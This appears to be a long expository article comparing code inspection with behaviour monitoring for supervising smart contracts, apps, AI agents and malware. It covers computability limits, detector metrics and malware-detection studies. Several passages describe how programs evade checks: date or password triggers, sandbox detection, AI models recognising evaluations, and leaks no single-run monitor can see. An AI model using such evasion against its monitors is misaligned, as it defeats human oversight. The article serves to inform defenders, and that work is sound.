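# Static code inspection versus observed behaviour for supervising populations of autonomous programs

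## What are the two ways of supervising autonomous programs?

Static analysis and dynamic analysis are the two basic methods for judging whether a program is safe to leave running on its own. Static analysis, or code inspection, means judging a program from its source code, compiled code or other files without running it. Dynamic analysis means judging it from a record of what it does when run. Programmers use both to find bugs, and security companies use both to find malware (software written to do harm). Anyone responsible for a large number of AI agents, systems in which an AI model chooses and takes actions through tools to reach a goal, now has the same choice of methods.

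### The supervisor's problem

A supervisor here is whoever is responsible for a whole population of programs, such as an app store operator or a company's security team. The programs come from many authors and act without a person approving each step.

A trading contract is a simple example of an autonomous program. It is a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that runs whenever a transaction calls it. It might hold two currencies and swap one for the other at a price set by a formula, at any hour, for anyone who asks. Coinspeaker's *Ethereum Deploys Record 8.7M Contracts in Q4 2025* (2025), using data from Token Terminal, put the number of smart contracts ever deployed on Ethereum at 91.7 million.

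Another example is a weather app on a phone, which checks the owner's location and fetches a forecast in the background. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* puts the store's catalogue at 2.17 million apps and the number of submissions reviewed in the year at 9.1 million, or about 25,000 a day.

The newest autonomous programs are AI agents. A programmer can tell one to fix a bug, and it will read files, run commands and edit code until it judges the job done. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computing hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models. It counts each continuously running session as one agent, but a million sessions may share a single AI model and the same orchestration code, the ordinary software that passes inputs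 to the model, gives it tools and carries out its actions. A supervisor might then need to inspect that code only once for all million sessions, whereas supervising by behaviour would mean watching each session.

Supervisors do not always know how many programs they are supervising. Columbus (2026), in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running*, reported that one Fortune 500 company had approved 300 AI agents but found 18,000 active on its endpoints (users' own computers, not test machines). The president of CrowdStrike, a security company, gave this example in a keynote introducing a product for securing AI agents, so it is probably a striking case rather than a typical one.

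Populations also change quickly, and most of their members are harmless. In an average week of 2025, Apple's customers received 46.6 billion automatic app updates. Each new version needs another review, because an approval covers only the version that the reviewer saw. Apple removed 90,608 apps for fraud during the year, roughly four for every hundred in the catalogue. That counts only the fraud Apple caught, and fraud is only one kind of harm, but it gives a rough idea of how few bad programs a supervisor is looking for among the ordinary ones.

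### One program from source code to running process

A small example from the Ethereum project's documentation shows what a supervisor can read or record. The page *Compiling smart contracts* gives the source code for a contract named Greeter, which has a single function, greet, that returns the word "Hello". The code is nine lines long, including blank ones, and is written in Solidity, the language programmers use for most smart contracts. Even someone who has never programmed could guess what it does.

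A compiler then translates those lines into bytecode, the form that the blockchain's computers run. Greeter's bytecode is a list of well over a hundred simple instructions, such as putting a number in temporary storage or jumping to another position in the list if two numbers match. A four-byte number, CFAE3217, replaces the name "greet", and the contract compares this number with the start of each incoming request. The word "Hello" is stored as 48656C6C6F, the numerical codes of its five letters. Lagouvardos, Bollanos and colleagues (2026) note that compiling a Solidity contract discards much of its structure and type information, which makes bytecode harder to reason about.

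Bytecode also shows operations that are not written in the source. Greeter's bytecode, for example, contains a check that cancels the call if the caller has attached money to it. The compiler adds this check because the programmer did not mark the function as able to receive payment.

Reading bytecode is still static analysis. *Static analysis* and *source-code analysis* are sometimes used as synonyms, but *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022) distinguishes them because an inspector can also examine compiled files. The difference matters in practice because an author can distribute a compiled program while withholding its source code. Vhito, Suaboot and colleagues (2026), in *FDM*, write that an inspector can extract an ordinary Windows program's calls to outside functions, readable text, section headings and metadata from the compiled file. A disassembler, which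 turns compiled code back into a list of instructions, reveals more.

Greeter's behaviour can be recorded only once somebody calls it. The record of one run is a trace, the sequence of actions the program took. The simplest trace has an entry for every instruction executed, according to *Basic traces*, part of the manual for go-ethereum, a program that runs an Ethereum node. Each entry gives the instruction's name and position, its cost in gas (the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation), the gas remaining and any error. It can also include the contract's memory and storage at that moment.

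The bytecode for greet contains one path for ordinary calls and another for paid calls, but a trace records only the path a call took. An ordinary call passes the payment check and returns "Hello", so its trace has no entry for the instructions that cancel a paid call. If a caller attached money, the trace would end in cancellation instead.

Sometimes a program's trace reveals more than its code. *Dynamic Neural Program Embedding for Program Repair* (2017) compares bubble sort and insertion sort, two standard methods of sorting a list. Their code looks very similar, and both put the numbers 8, 5, 1, 4 and 3 in order, but they move the numbers in different steps, so their traces differ. Someone comparing the traces could therefore tell apart two programs that a reader skimming the code might confuse.

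An inspector who reads only the source code is also trusting the compiler, because the bytecode that actually runs can differ from the source. In February 2026 the Solidity team released a fix for a compiler bug that affected contracts clearing two variables of the same type, one permanent and one temporary. With certain settings, the compiler could emit the wrong instruction for one of them, so that the contract cleared something its author had meant to keep. The team found only three deployed contracts with the affected pattern across all compatible blockchains. Similar bugs do recur. Solidity's *All security alert posts* run from 2016 to July 2026, when the team announced two more bugs, one of which could make separate calls of the same function share variables that should have been separate. For most contracts the risk is tiny.

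### Before release and in real use

A supervisor can watch a program's behaviour before anyone uses it, though people often associate only code inspection with that stage. The supervisor runs the suspect program in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and records what it does. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, stresses the isolation. Software inside can reach only the resources it is authorised to use, and usually not the file system or the network. Vhito and colleagues describe work in which researchers ran both malware and ordinary software this way, logged each program's requests to the operating system, and trained a detector on the logs.

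Runtime monitoring means watching a program during real use. A sandbox test also involves watching the program run, but it happens before real use, as code review does.

| Setting | What the supervisor examines | Usual timing | Who supplies the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Source code, compiled code, other files | Before release | Nobody; the program does not run |
| Sandbox run | A trace from a test | Before release | The tester |
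| Runtime monitoring | A trace from real use | After release | Real users, and any attackers |

The last column accounts for much of the difference between a sandbox and real use. A tester has to guess which inputs will matter. This is especially hard for AI agents because, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains, developers build them to work flexibly, without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) adds that an AI system may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. It also cites cases in which AI models detected that they were being evaluated, so those models may act differently in tests than in use. A sandbox trace is good evidence of what a program did in the sandbox, but it may not show what the program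 will do on a user's computer.

Monitoring also has a drawback, because the program is already running. Whether a supervisor can still prevent harm depends on when the checking takes place. Cook and Ernst (2003), in *WODA 2003*, distinguish offline techniques, which work on a recorded trace, from online techniques, which work while the system is still producing its behaviour. An investigator who goes through yesterday's blockchain transactions is working offline, and can explain a theft but not stop it.

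*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes an online monitor. Each time the agent acts, the monitor adds the event to the trace and checks the whole trace so far against a list of safety rules. If the agent has broken a rule, the monitor pauses it, rolls back its action or passes the case to someone else. If the trace doesn't yet show whether a rule has been broken, the monitor advances a counter for that rule and continues. For example, if a rule forbids sending customer records outside the company, neither reading the records nor opening a connection to an outside address breaks it, and only the whole trace shows that the agent did both. The design assumes a complete record that nobody can alter undetected, and without one a clean result is little evidence that the agent followed the rules.

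Code inspection can continue after release. Vhito and colleagues describe modern endpoint protection software as working in stages. A scanner on the user's machine first compares each incoming file with signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware, and quarantines any match. If nothing matches, a second component scores the file's behaviour. If the score is high enough, the software sends the file to the security company's computers, where automated tools and human analysts examine both its code and its behaviour. The company then distributes new signatures to every customer. Static inspection comes first because matching a signature is quick and uses few resources.

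### Capability, intent and conduct

A supervisor who asks whether a program is dangerous may be asking about its capability (what it can do), the intent behind it (what its author or user means it to do), or its conduct (what it has done). The evidence for each comes from a different source.

Code is the natural evidence for what an agent can do. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) rated agents built with AutoGen, an open-source framework, without running any of them. One of their ratings covered the actions an agent can take. An agent that can only hold a conversation gets the lowest rating, one with a fixed set of tools gets the middle rating, and one that can execute code it has written gets the highest, because it can do almost anything software can do. Inspectors can largely determine this rating from the orchestration code, often from a single setting.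 That setting doesn't show whether the agent has ever deleted a file it should have kept. Cihon and colleagues warn that inspection misses behaviour that emerges only in real or complex environments.

Conduct is what traces record. A trace that shows an agent deleting the file settles the question for that run, without any theory of how the agent works. A thousand clean traces are weaker evidence than they look, because, as Ernst (2003), in *Static and dynamic analysis*, argued, a dynamic method generalises from a subset of the possible executions. (Ernst made the same point about some static methods.)

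Intent is hard to judge from either the code or the trace. A disk-encryption tool and a piece of ransomware both replace a person's files with scrambled copies. They differ in whether the owner asked for this and who holds the key, and the program's code and behaviour need not reveal either fact. The supervisor therefore needs an outside standard, such as the description in the app store, the permissions the user granted, or a written specification. Rao and colleagues' first monitoring category is whether a system continues "to work as intended", which nobody can judge without knowing what was intended. In practice, this difficulty leads to false alarms. Vhito and colleagues observe that behaviour-based detectors may raise more of them than other kinds because legitimate software sometimes acts suspiciously.

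The intended purpose of a trading contract or a weather app stays fairly steady from day to day, but an AI agent's purpose changes with each instruction. Deleting a folder is correct if the user asked for a clean-up but a serious error if the user asked for a summary, even though the agent has the same capability in both cases.

All three differ in the Solidity bug. The programmer intended to clear a temporary variable, but the bytecode could clear a permanent one. Only the traces would show whether any contract ever did so, because that depends on which transactions people sent to it.

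### Measuring how well a detector works

Whichever method a supervisor uses, the result is usually a detector that flags some programs and passes the rest. Four numbers describe how well it does. Take 1,000 programs, of which 20 are harmful, and a detector that gives these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

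The base rate is the share of the population that is harmful (here 20 of 1,000, or 2%). Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful programs that the detector flags (18 of 20, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless programs that it flags (49 of 980, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged programs that are harmful (18 of 67, or about 27%).

So a detector that catches nine harmful programs in ten, and wrongly flags only one harmless program in twenty, is still wrong about nearly three-quarters of the programs it flags. There is no trick in this. Harmless programs outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, and a small share of a large group can easily exceed a large share of a small one. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

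precision = (*r* × *b*) / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Laboratory results can mislead because a detector's precision depends on the base rate in the population being tested. Vhito and colleagues mention one study of Android malware whose test set held 396 malicious apps and 1,126 harmless ones, a base rate of 26%. On that mixture, the detector in the table would reach a precision of about 86% without any improvement to the detector itself.

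Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide when harmful programs are rare. The detector in the table is right about 949 programs in 1,000, or 94.9%. A detector that flagged nothing would be right about 980, but it would catch no harmful programs. Vhito and colleagues report 97.46% accuracy in telling malware from harmless software for the model with the best ratio of accuracy to computing resources. To judge what that would mean for an app store, a reader would also need to know the recall, the false-positive rate and how much malware the store contains.

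Many detectors produce a score and flag whatever exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold generally catches more harmful programs but also wrongly flags more harmless ones, so the supervisor has some choice about which errors to make. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A false alarm before release delays a developer, whereas one during real use may halt a program in the middle of somebody's work.

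## What can each method establish in principle?

The advantage of code inspection is that a program's code covers every run the program could have, whereas a trace covers only one. But it is hard to work out from code how a program will behave, and mathematicians have known since the 1950s that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. A monitor avoids that difficulty by recording what the program does, but the record gives no information about runs that were not observed.

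### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no general method can decide from a program's code whether the program has a given behavioural property, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. A behavioural property concerns what a program does when run, such as whether it ever deletes the user's files. Properties of the text are much easier to check, and any text editor can find whether the code contains the word "delete".

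The usual proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. Now suppose that somebody had a perfect checker for file deletion, and wanted to know whether some program A finishes on some input. They could write a new program, T, with two steps:

1. Run A on that input, inside an emulator that keeps A away from any real files.
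2. Delete the user's files.

Suppose a program T first runs another program, A, which cannot delete files, and then deletes files itself. T deletes files exactly when A finishes, because if A runs forever, T never reaches the second step. A perfect checker for file deletion could therefore determine whether A finishes by inspecting T's code, without running it. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for leaking passwords, or for almost any other behaviour put in place of the second step.

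Rice also showed that considering only programs that return an answer for every input does not help. But the theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs, and Rice added that "special methods for particular functions" will exist. For example, anyone who reads Greeter's nine lines can be sure that it deletes nothing.

### Sound and complete analysis

An analysis is sound if every program it passes is safe, and complete if it passes every safe program. In the terms of the previous section, a sound detector has a recall of 100% and a complete one has a false-positive rate of zero. Either is easy to achieve alone, since an analyser that rejects every program is sound and one that passes every program is complete. Rice's theorem means that no analyser that always gives a verdict can be both sound and complete for a behavioural property across all programs.

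One way around this problem is to let the analyser return "unknown". All its other verdicts can then be correct, but the supervisor still has to handle the programs marked "unknown", giving up soundness if it passes them and completeness if it rejects them.

Another option is to err deliberately on one side. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives the example of a supervisor who wants only programs that eventually finish. No analyser can decide that in general, but one can decide whether a program always finishes within 100 steps. A program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time, so the analyser can try every possible input of that length. Accepting only programs that pass this test is sound, but it wrongly rejects a program that takes 101 steps.

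Trying every input is possible in principle but can be impractical. If an input is 100 symbols long and each symbol is a 0 or a 1, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ inputs, and a computer testing a billion a second would need some 40 trillion years. Smart contracts have the same problem. Capretto, Ceresa and Sánchez explain in *Transaction Monitoring of Smart Contracts* that every instruction uses up gas and nobody can add more once a transaction has begun, so every transaction ends. Rice's theorem therefore does not rule out deciding how a single transaction behaves, but there are still far too many possible inputs to try them all.

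A supervisor can also accept only programs written in a restricted form that makes checking feasible. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows how much the choice of restriction matters for the rules that govern AI agents. If the rules use running totals that only go up, and compare each total only with a fixed limit, such as a daily cap on payments, an analyser can always tell whether a set of rules could ever block anything. If the rules can instead use two counters that go down as well as up, and test whether each has reached zero, no analyser can do this for every set of rules.

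### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor can stop a program when it is about to delete a file, without predicting beforehand whether it ever will. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it sees only the steps of the current run and can only stop the program. A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens, where any run that breaks the rule does so at a definite point and nothing later in the run can undo the violation.

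Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file yet. It allows sending until the first read, then stops the program at any attempt to send. Ordinary access control, which limits who may do what to which files, is also a safety property.

A rule that every request must eventually get an answer is not a safety property. However long a user has waited, the answer might still come, so the monitor never has grounds to step in. Requiring an answer within 60 seconds makes the rule a safety property, because any run that breaks it does so at a definite moment.

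Even then the monitor may not be able to enforce it, since stopping a slow program does not produce an answer. Schneider noted that monitors cannot enforce every safety property. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues refined the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of a deadline.

Irreversible actions cause a related problem. Ray considers a rule requiring an AI agent to issue a confirmation after every payment. A monitor that must allow or block each action immediately cannot enforce this rule, because it cannot reverse a payment that goes unconfirmed, and blocking payments would obstruct honest agents. A monitor that can hold each payment until the agent issues the confirmation can enforce the rule.

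What a monitor can establish also depends on how much of a run it observes. Capretto and colleagues describe a flash loan, in which a smart contract lends money without security on condition that the borrower repays within the same transaction. If the lender's monitor checks only the call that makes the loan, it can require repayment before that call ends, but this shuts out an honest borrower who wants to combine loans from two lenders before investing the money. Otherwise, it must release the money without ensuring repayment. A monitor that compared the lender's balance at the start and end of the whole transaction would avoid both problems, but Capretto and colleagues show that the usual ways in which blockchains execute transactions do not allow such a monitor.

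### Static analysis, monitoring and rewriting compared

Hamlen and colleagues classify static analysis and monitoring in one scheme with a third method, program rewriting, in which the supervisor alters a program before running it. The altered program must obey the rule, and if the original already obeyed it, the alteration must not change its behaviour.

| Method | A rule it can enforce exactly | A rule it cannot |
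|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | The program finishes within 100 steps | The program never writes to the boot sector |
| Monitoring | The program never writes to the boot sector | The program acts as if a secret file did not exist |
| Rewriting | The program acts as if a secret file did not exist | The program finishes on at least one input |

(The boot sector is the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up. The final entry assumes that rewriting may not change which inputs a program finishes on.)

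Static analysis can enforce exactly the decidable properties, meaning those for which some procedure always finishes with the right yes or no. Monitoring can enforce at most a wider class, the co-recursively enumerable properties. For each of these, some procedure can detect, in finite time, any program that violates the property, but it may run forever on a program that satisfies it. Monitors cannot enforce every property in this class because they sometimes detect a violation too late. Suppose a program releases a shared resource and then uses it again. By the time the monitor detects this, another program may already have the resource. Hamlen and colleagues therefore take the properties that monitors can enforce to be those in this class that program rewriting can also enforce.

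In this scheme a monitor can enforce every rule that static analysis can, since it could carry out the same analysis when the program loads. But Hamlen and colleagues point out that static analysis finds a problem before any harm occurs and does not slow the program down, whereas a monitor may detect the problem late in a run and leave somebody to undo half-finished work. The result assumes that both methods have the same information. An analyser with the source code may be able to enforce rules that a monitor with only the compiled program cannot.

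Their "static analysis" is also broader than usual. It includes running a program for a limited time, as long as the verdict comes before real use, so a time-limited sandbox test counts as static. The theoretical advantage of monitoring applies to monitoring in real use, not in sandboxes.

### Rules that no single run can break

The secret file in the table is an example of a rule that is hard to check from traces. Whether a program reacts to the file depends on what it would have done without it, and no single run contains both cases. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) introduced the term hyperproperty for a rule about the whole set of a system's possible runs. They describe a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A system that always outputs the secret bit leaks it completely, yet each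 of its runs is also a possible run of the harmless system. A limit on average response time across all runs is another hyperproperty, because one slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents. In its example, a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. The assistant offers slot 10 when a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 when that same busy slot is a confidential interview. Both offered slots are free, so neither offer looks wrong, but comparing the two runs shows that the reason for the busy slot affected the offer. The paper proves that a monitor that judges one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this kind, because each run on its own is compliant and flagging it would be a false alarm.

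They also gave the example to nine AI models acting as judges, with 30 trials each. When the judges saw one action at a time, eight never blocked anything, and the ninth blocked an action in three trials, about as often as it blocked a harmless version. When they saw both runs together, eight judges caught the leak every time, and Llama-4-Maverick caught it in 17 of 30 trials. None of the six guardrail designs that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs.

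Code analysis works better here, at least for ordinary programs, because it can follow a secret through every path in the code. Hamlen and colleagues cite JFlow, a tool that does this. Rewriting a program can remove the need for this analysis. If the supervisor alters the program so that every directory listing omits the secret file, the program cannot react to that file. Similarly, Pandey and colleagues suggest generating the scheduling assistant's offers from the free and busy times alone.

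### A program with a rare trigger

Suppose that a weather app contains these lines:

```
show(fetch_forecast(location))
if today() == "1 March":
    send_to_author(contacts)
```

Someone reading the code sees the theft on any day of the year, but a tester who runs the app on 12 June records it looking up the location, fetching a forecast and showing it, as a legitimate app would. A trace of every instruction would also show the app checking the date, which might make a careful tester suspicious, but it would not show what the app does on 1 March.

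If each test independently has a probability *p* of setting off the harmful behaviour, the chance that *n* tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the weather app, *p* is 1 in 365 if the tester sets the phone's clock to a random date for each test.

| Chance per run | Caught in 10 runs | Caught in 100 runs | Caught in 1,000 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
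|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 99.997% | almost 100% | 29 |
| 1 in 365 | 2.7% | 24% | 94% | 1,092 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | about 3 million |

If each random run has a small probability *p* of triggering a behaviour, a tester needs about 3/*p* runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who suspected that the trigger was a date could do better by trying all 365 in turn, and one who had read the code would need only one run. But the trigger could instead be a password. There are about 209 billion passwords of eight lower-case letters, so even at 1,000 random guesses a second, a 95% chance of finding it would take about 20 years.

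A password can defeat the code reader as well. The author can encrypt the harmful instructions with it and leave it out of the program. The reader can then see that the program decrypts something and runs it, which is suspicious, but can't see what the instructions are.

By the same arithmetic, a clean test record proves little. Pandey and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent and saw no violations in 10 runs of one task or in 80 of another. With 95% confidence, 10 clean runs show only that the true violation rate is below 26%, and 80 show that it is below 3.7%. A rate just under 3.7% would still mean nearly 37,000 violations in a million sessions.

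Repetition can also work against the supervisor. If an agent attempts a violation at each of *H* steps and a monitor misses each one with probability β, Ray gives the chance that at least one gets through as 1 − (1 − β)ᴴ. A monitor that misses only 1% of violations has a 63% chance of missing at least one of 100 attempts.

### When the runs are not independent

Both calculations assume that runs are independent. Ray's formula fails if blocking an action changes what the agent tries afterwards, and Ray found that it can. In 389 pairs of runs, one with a monitor and one without, 34 attacks succeeded only without the monitor, but five succeeded only with it.

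The weather app breaks the assumption in another way. Monitoring a million phones would not expose its trigger any earlier than monitoring one, because the date is the same on all of them. Every copy of the app would behave well until the end of February, and then all of them would steal their users' address books on the same day.

Testing fails most seriously when the program can detect that it is being tested. An app might check the phone for photographs and behave well if it finds none. If the tester's phones never have photographs, *p* is zero in every test, and 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ is zero however large *n* is. Suppose instead that there is only a 90% chance that the app recognises the laboratory, but that all the tests share the same set-up. Unlimited testing would then catch it at most 10% of the time, because the app would recognise either every test or none. Some malware checks for sandboxes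 in this way, and some AI models detect when they are being evaluated.

Software doping is hidden software behaviour that serves the manufacturer against the user's interests. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) cites the diesel cars whose software turned off emission cleaning outside test conditions, and defines a standard called robust cleanness. The manufacturer and user agree on some normal inputs and outputs, and on how far each may vary. As long as the inputs stay close to normal, the outputs must too. Testers can look for violations by changing the official test slightly, for example by driving a little faster, and checking whether emissions jump. *Is your software on dope?* (2017) classifies freedom from doping as a hyperproperty, which fits this approach because testers find violations by comparing runs.

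### Input that arrives after release

A weather app could fetch a file from its author's server every morning and carry out whatever instructions it contains. During the review, the file might contain only instructions for drawing a map. A month later, the author could replace them with instructions to copy the user's contacts, without changing the app's code.

In the model used by Hamlen and colleagues, each program has an input tape holding information that the supervisor cannot see in advance, such as what users will type. The code fixes how the program responds to each possible input, but not which input it will get. Someone reading the weather app's code can therefore establish that it may do anything the phone permits, but not what it will do next month. Rejecting every program that runs downloaded instructions would be sound, but it would also rule out web browsers. A sandbox test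 before release cannot establish what the app will do later either, because it records only what the app did with that day's file. The supervisor can find the theft only by inspecting each new file as it arrives or by monitoring the app in use.

AI agents are designed to take instructions from users and to read web pages and emails that nobody had written when the agent was released. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that runtime monitors offer the best practical protection for these agents, but guarantee safety only for the next step or a short way ahead. Model checking, which explores every possible state of a system, can check rules about longer sequences of actions, but realistic tasks have too many states to explore.

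## Which method is better at catching malware?

Neither method is better overall. Code inspection catches most malware, partly because it needs so little computing power that it can be applied to every file, and behavioural detection catches some of what is left. Security companies use the two in sequence, which makes a fair comparison difficult because code inspection has already dealt with the easy cases by the time a behavioural detector examines a program.

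### The usual order of defences

Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, pieced together a typical sequence of checks from security companies' public documentation. If someone receives a program as an email attachment, for example, the security software on their computer first compares the file with signatures and with blocklists of known malicious files. If nothing matches, a static classifier scores the file. This machine-learning model, trained on many labelled files, picks out combinations of features (such as byte sequences and imported functions) that are more common in malware.

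If either stage gives a clear verdict, the software blocks the file or allows it to run. Otherwise the file runs when the user clicks on it, and a behavioural detector classifies the resulting trace. By then any malware is already running, so the software can only limit the damage. Running every doubtful file in a sandbox first would avoid this, but Kaya and colleagues say the delay would be unacceptable. Security companies mainly use sandboxes on their own premises, to study samples and train detectors.

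If code inspection catches a share *s* of all malware, and behavioural detection then catches a share *d* of the rest, together they catch *s* + (1 − *s*) × *d*. In an illustration from Kaya and colleagues, *s* is 95% and *d* is 80%, so the total is 99%.

According to Vhito and colleagues, analysts making a new signature first look up the suspicious file on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. If it has no report, they analyse the file themselves, write a signature and check that it does not match the wrong programs. This is a lot of work for each new threat, and the paper cites an AV-TEST Institute count of more than 30 million new strains of malware and unwanted software in the first half of 2026, or over 160,000 a day.

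### Packing and one-off programs

Malware authors can escape a signature by changing the file without changing what the program does. They often do this by packing, which compresses or encrypts the program and attaches a short routine that restores the original when the program starts. The bytes on the disk are now different, so a signature taken from the original instructions no longer matches. But the program still has to unpack itself to run, so its trace shows much the same actions as before. This was one of the main reasons researchers built malware sandboxes.

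AI has made it easier to write a program that nobody has seen before. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a break-in that the security company Huntress investigated. The attacker ran an AI-written script that listed the users and computers on the victim's network. Because the script was a one-off, no signature for it existed. But the attacker also logged in remotely with stolen credentials and copied data out with legitimate cloud tools, so a behavioural detector would have had familiar actions to look for.

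Packing harms static classifiers much less than it harms signatures. Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, found packers or similar protection on 22% of 67,000 malware files, though they may have missed some custom-made ones. Their static classifier did about equally well on malware families (groups of related malicious programs) that used packing heavily and on families that did not. The correlation between packing and accuracy was close to zero (0.015).

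Dambra and colleagues explain this by noting that common packers leave parts of a file untouched. Some also use weak encryption with a fixed key, so a distinctive sequence of bytes is still distinctive after encryption. Packing makes it hard for an analyst to work out what a program does, but a classifier only has to recognise that the file resembles known malware. Malware authors could still design new packers to defeat classifiers.

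### Static and dynamic detectors on the same files

The 67,000 files came from a controlled comparison of the two methods. Between August 2021 and March 2022, Dambra and colleagues collected 100 files from each of 670 malware families and added 16,611 harmless programs. From each file they extracted up to 30,000 static features, such as short sequences of bytes, readable text and the names of imported functions. They also ran each file for up to five minutes in a sandbox filled with popular apps and ordinary documents, and recorded up to 90,000 dynamic features, such as which files it opened and which processes it started. They then trained the same kind of classifier on the static features alone, the dynamic features alone, and both together.

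Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. A detector with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 score of 0.18, although the ordinary average of the two is 0.55.

| Features | Recall | F1 score | Families separated perfectly from harmless files | Accuracy on unseen families |
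|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 95.7% | 0.957 | 36% | 81.5% |
| Dynamic | 89.2% | 0.926 | 69% | 89.8% |
| Both | 93.4% | 0.948 | 67% | 90.8% |

Static features produced a higher F1 score than dynamic features, and adding dynamic features to them lowered the score slightly. Yet the dynamic detector perfectly separated nearly twice as many families as the static one. It scored lower overall because it failed completely on some of the others, with an average recall of zero in each of its ten worst families. The static detector's recall in its ten worst families was between 40% and 62%.

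The static detector did worst on viruses that attach themselves to harmless files, since much of the infected file is harmless, and on "grayware", which is unwanted but not clearly malicious. Some of the dynamic detector's failures may have come from programs that did little in the sandbox, for instance because a server they depended on had shut down. Many traces had gaps, but Dambra and colleagues found no significant link between the gaps and whether the detector recognised a family as malware. The gaps were significantly linked only to whether it could identify a file's family.

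The last column of the table comes from a separate test on 18,000 malware files from 1,500 families that were not in the training data. Here the dynamic detector did better than the static one. A new family may share few bytes with older ones but still have to do similar things, such as changing the settings that start a program automatically. But on another set of malware, which antivirus companies had not assigned to any family, the static detector scored 94.3% and the dynamic one 80.5%. The combined detector came first on both sets, so adding dynamic features was more useful for unfamiliar malware than for familiar ones.

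The files in these tests were fairly easy to classify. At least 20 antivirus products already recognised 93% of the malware, and the harmless programs came from a moderated software collection. Half of the files in each test were malicious, which also inflates precision. The static detector's figures imply a false-positive rate of about 4.4%. In a population where 2% of programs are harmful, its precision would fall from about 96% to about 31%.

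An older and much smaller comparison favoured dynamic analysis. Damodaran, Di Troia and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparison of Static, Dynamic, and Hybrid Analysis for Malware Detection*, used hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of sequences. They trained each model on one malware family and measured how closely other files resembled it. They extracted two kinds of sequence, the program's requests to Windows and its processor instructions, each both by disassembling the file and by running it.

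The study measured the chance that a randomly chosen malware file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For requests to Windows, the average over six families was 0.98 with dynamic data and 0.92 with static data. Most of that difference came from two families, and static data was slightly better for three of the other four. The gap was wider for processor instructions, with 0.91 for dynamic data and 0.71 for static data. Training on dynamic data and then scoring files statically would have taken less work than running every file, but when the models used requests to Windows, it did worse than a purely static approach for all six families.

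Damodaran and colleagues used only 745 malware files and 40 harmless ones, all of them standard Windows programs, so their study is weak evidence about detection in general. But it helps explain the result from Dambra and colleagues. Damodaran and colleagues compared the same kind of information obtained by reading a file and by running it, and the sequence from the run was usually more useful. The static detector in the Dambra study could also use raw bytes, which accounted for about half of its total feature importance. Reading a file gives a detector more kinds of evidence, even if each kind is less informative about behaviour.

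Damodaran and colleagues add that dynamic analysis would probably be impractical for scanning large numbers of files. In the study by Dambra and colleagues, the monitoring software alone more than doubled the malware's average running time.

### From the sandbox to real computers

In both comparisons, the dynamic detectors were trained and tested on traces recorded under test conditions. Kaya and colleagues studied how well such detectors work on traces from real users' computers. An antivirus company had recorded about a million of these traces between January and July 2018, on Windows computers in more than 100 countries. They came from about 900 malicious programs and 25,000 harmless ones, none of which the company's earlier checks could classify. For comparison, Kaya and colleagues gathered sandbox traces of about 150,000 programs from the same period or slightly earlier.

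They reproduced three published designs of behavioural detector, trained them on programs first seen before April 2018, and tested them on later ones. In each test they set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless programs. The table gives the approximate recall of the best design.

| Traces used for training | Traces used for testing | Recall | Recall after improvements |
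|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | 95% | not applicable |
| Sandbox | Real computers | 17% | 22% |
| Real computers | Real computers | 49% | 52% |

If 2% of the programs were harmful, the precision at these recalls (before improvements) would be 66%, 26% and 50%.

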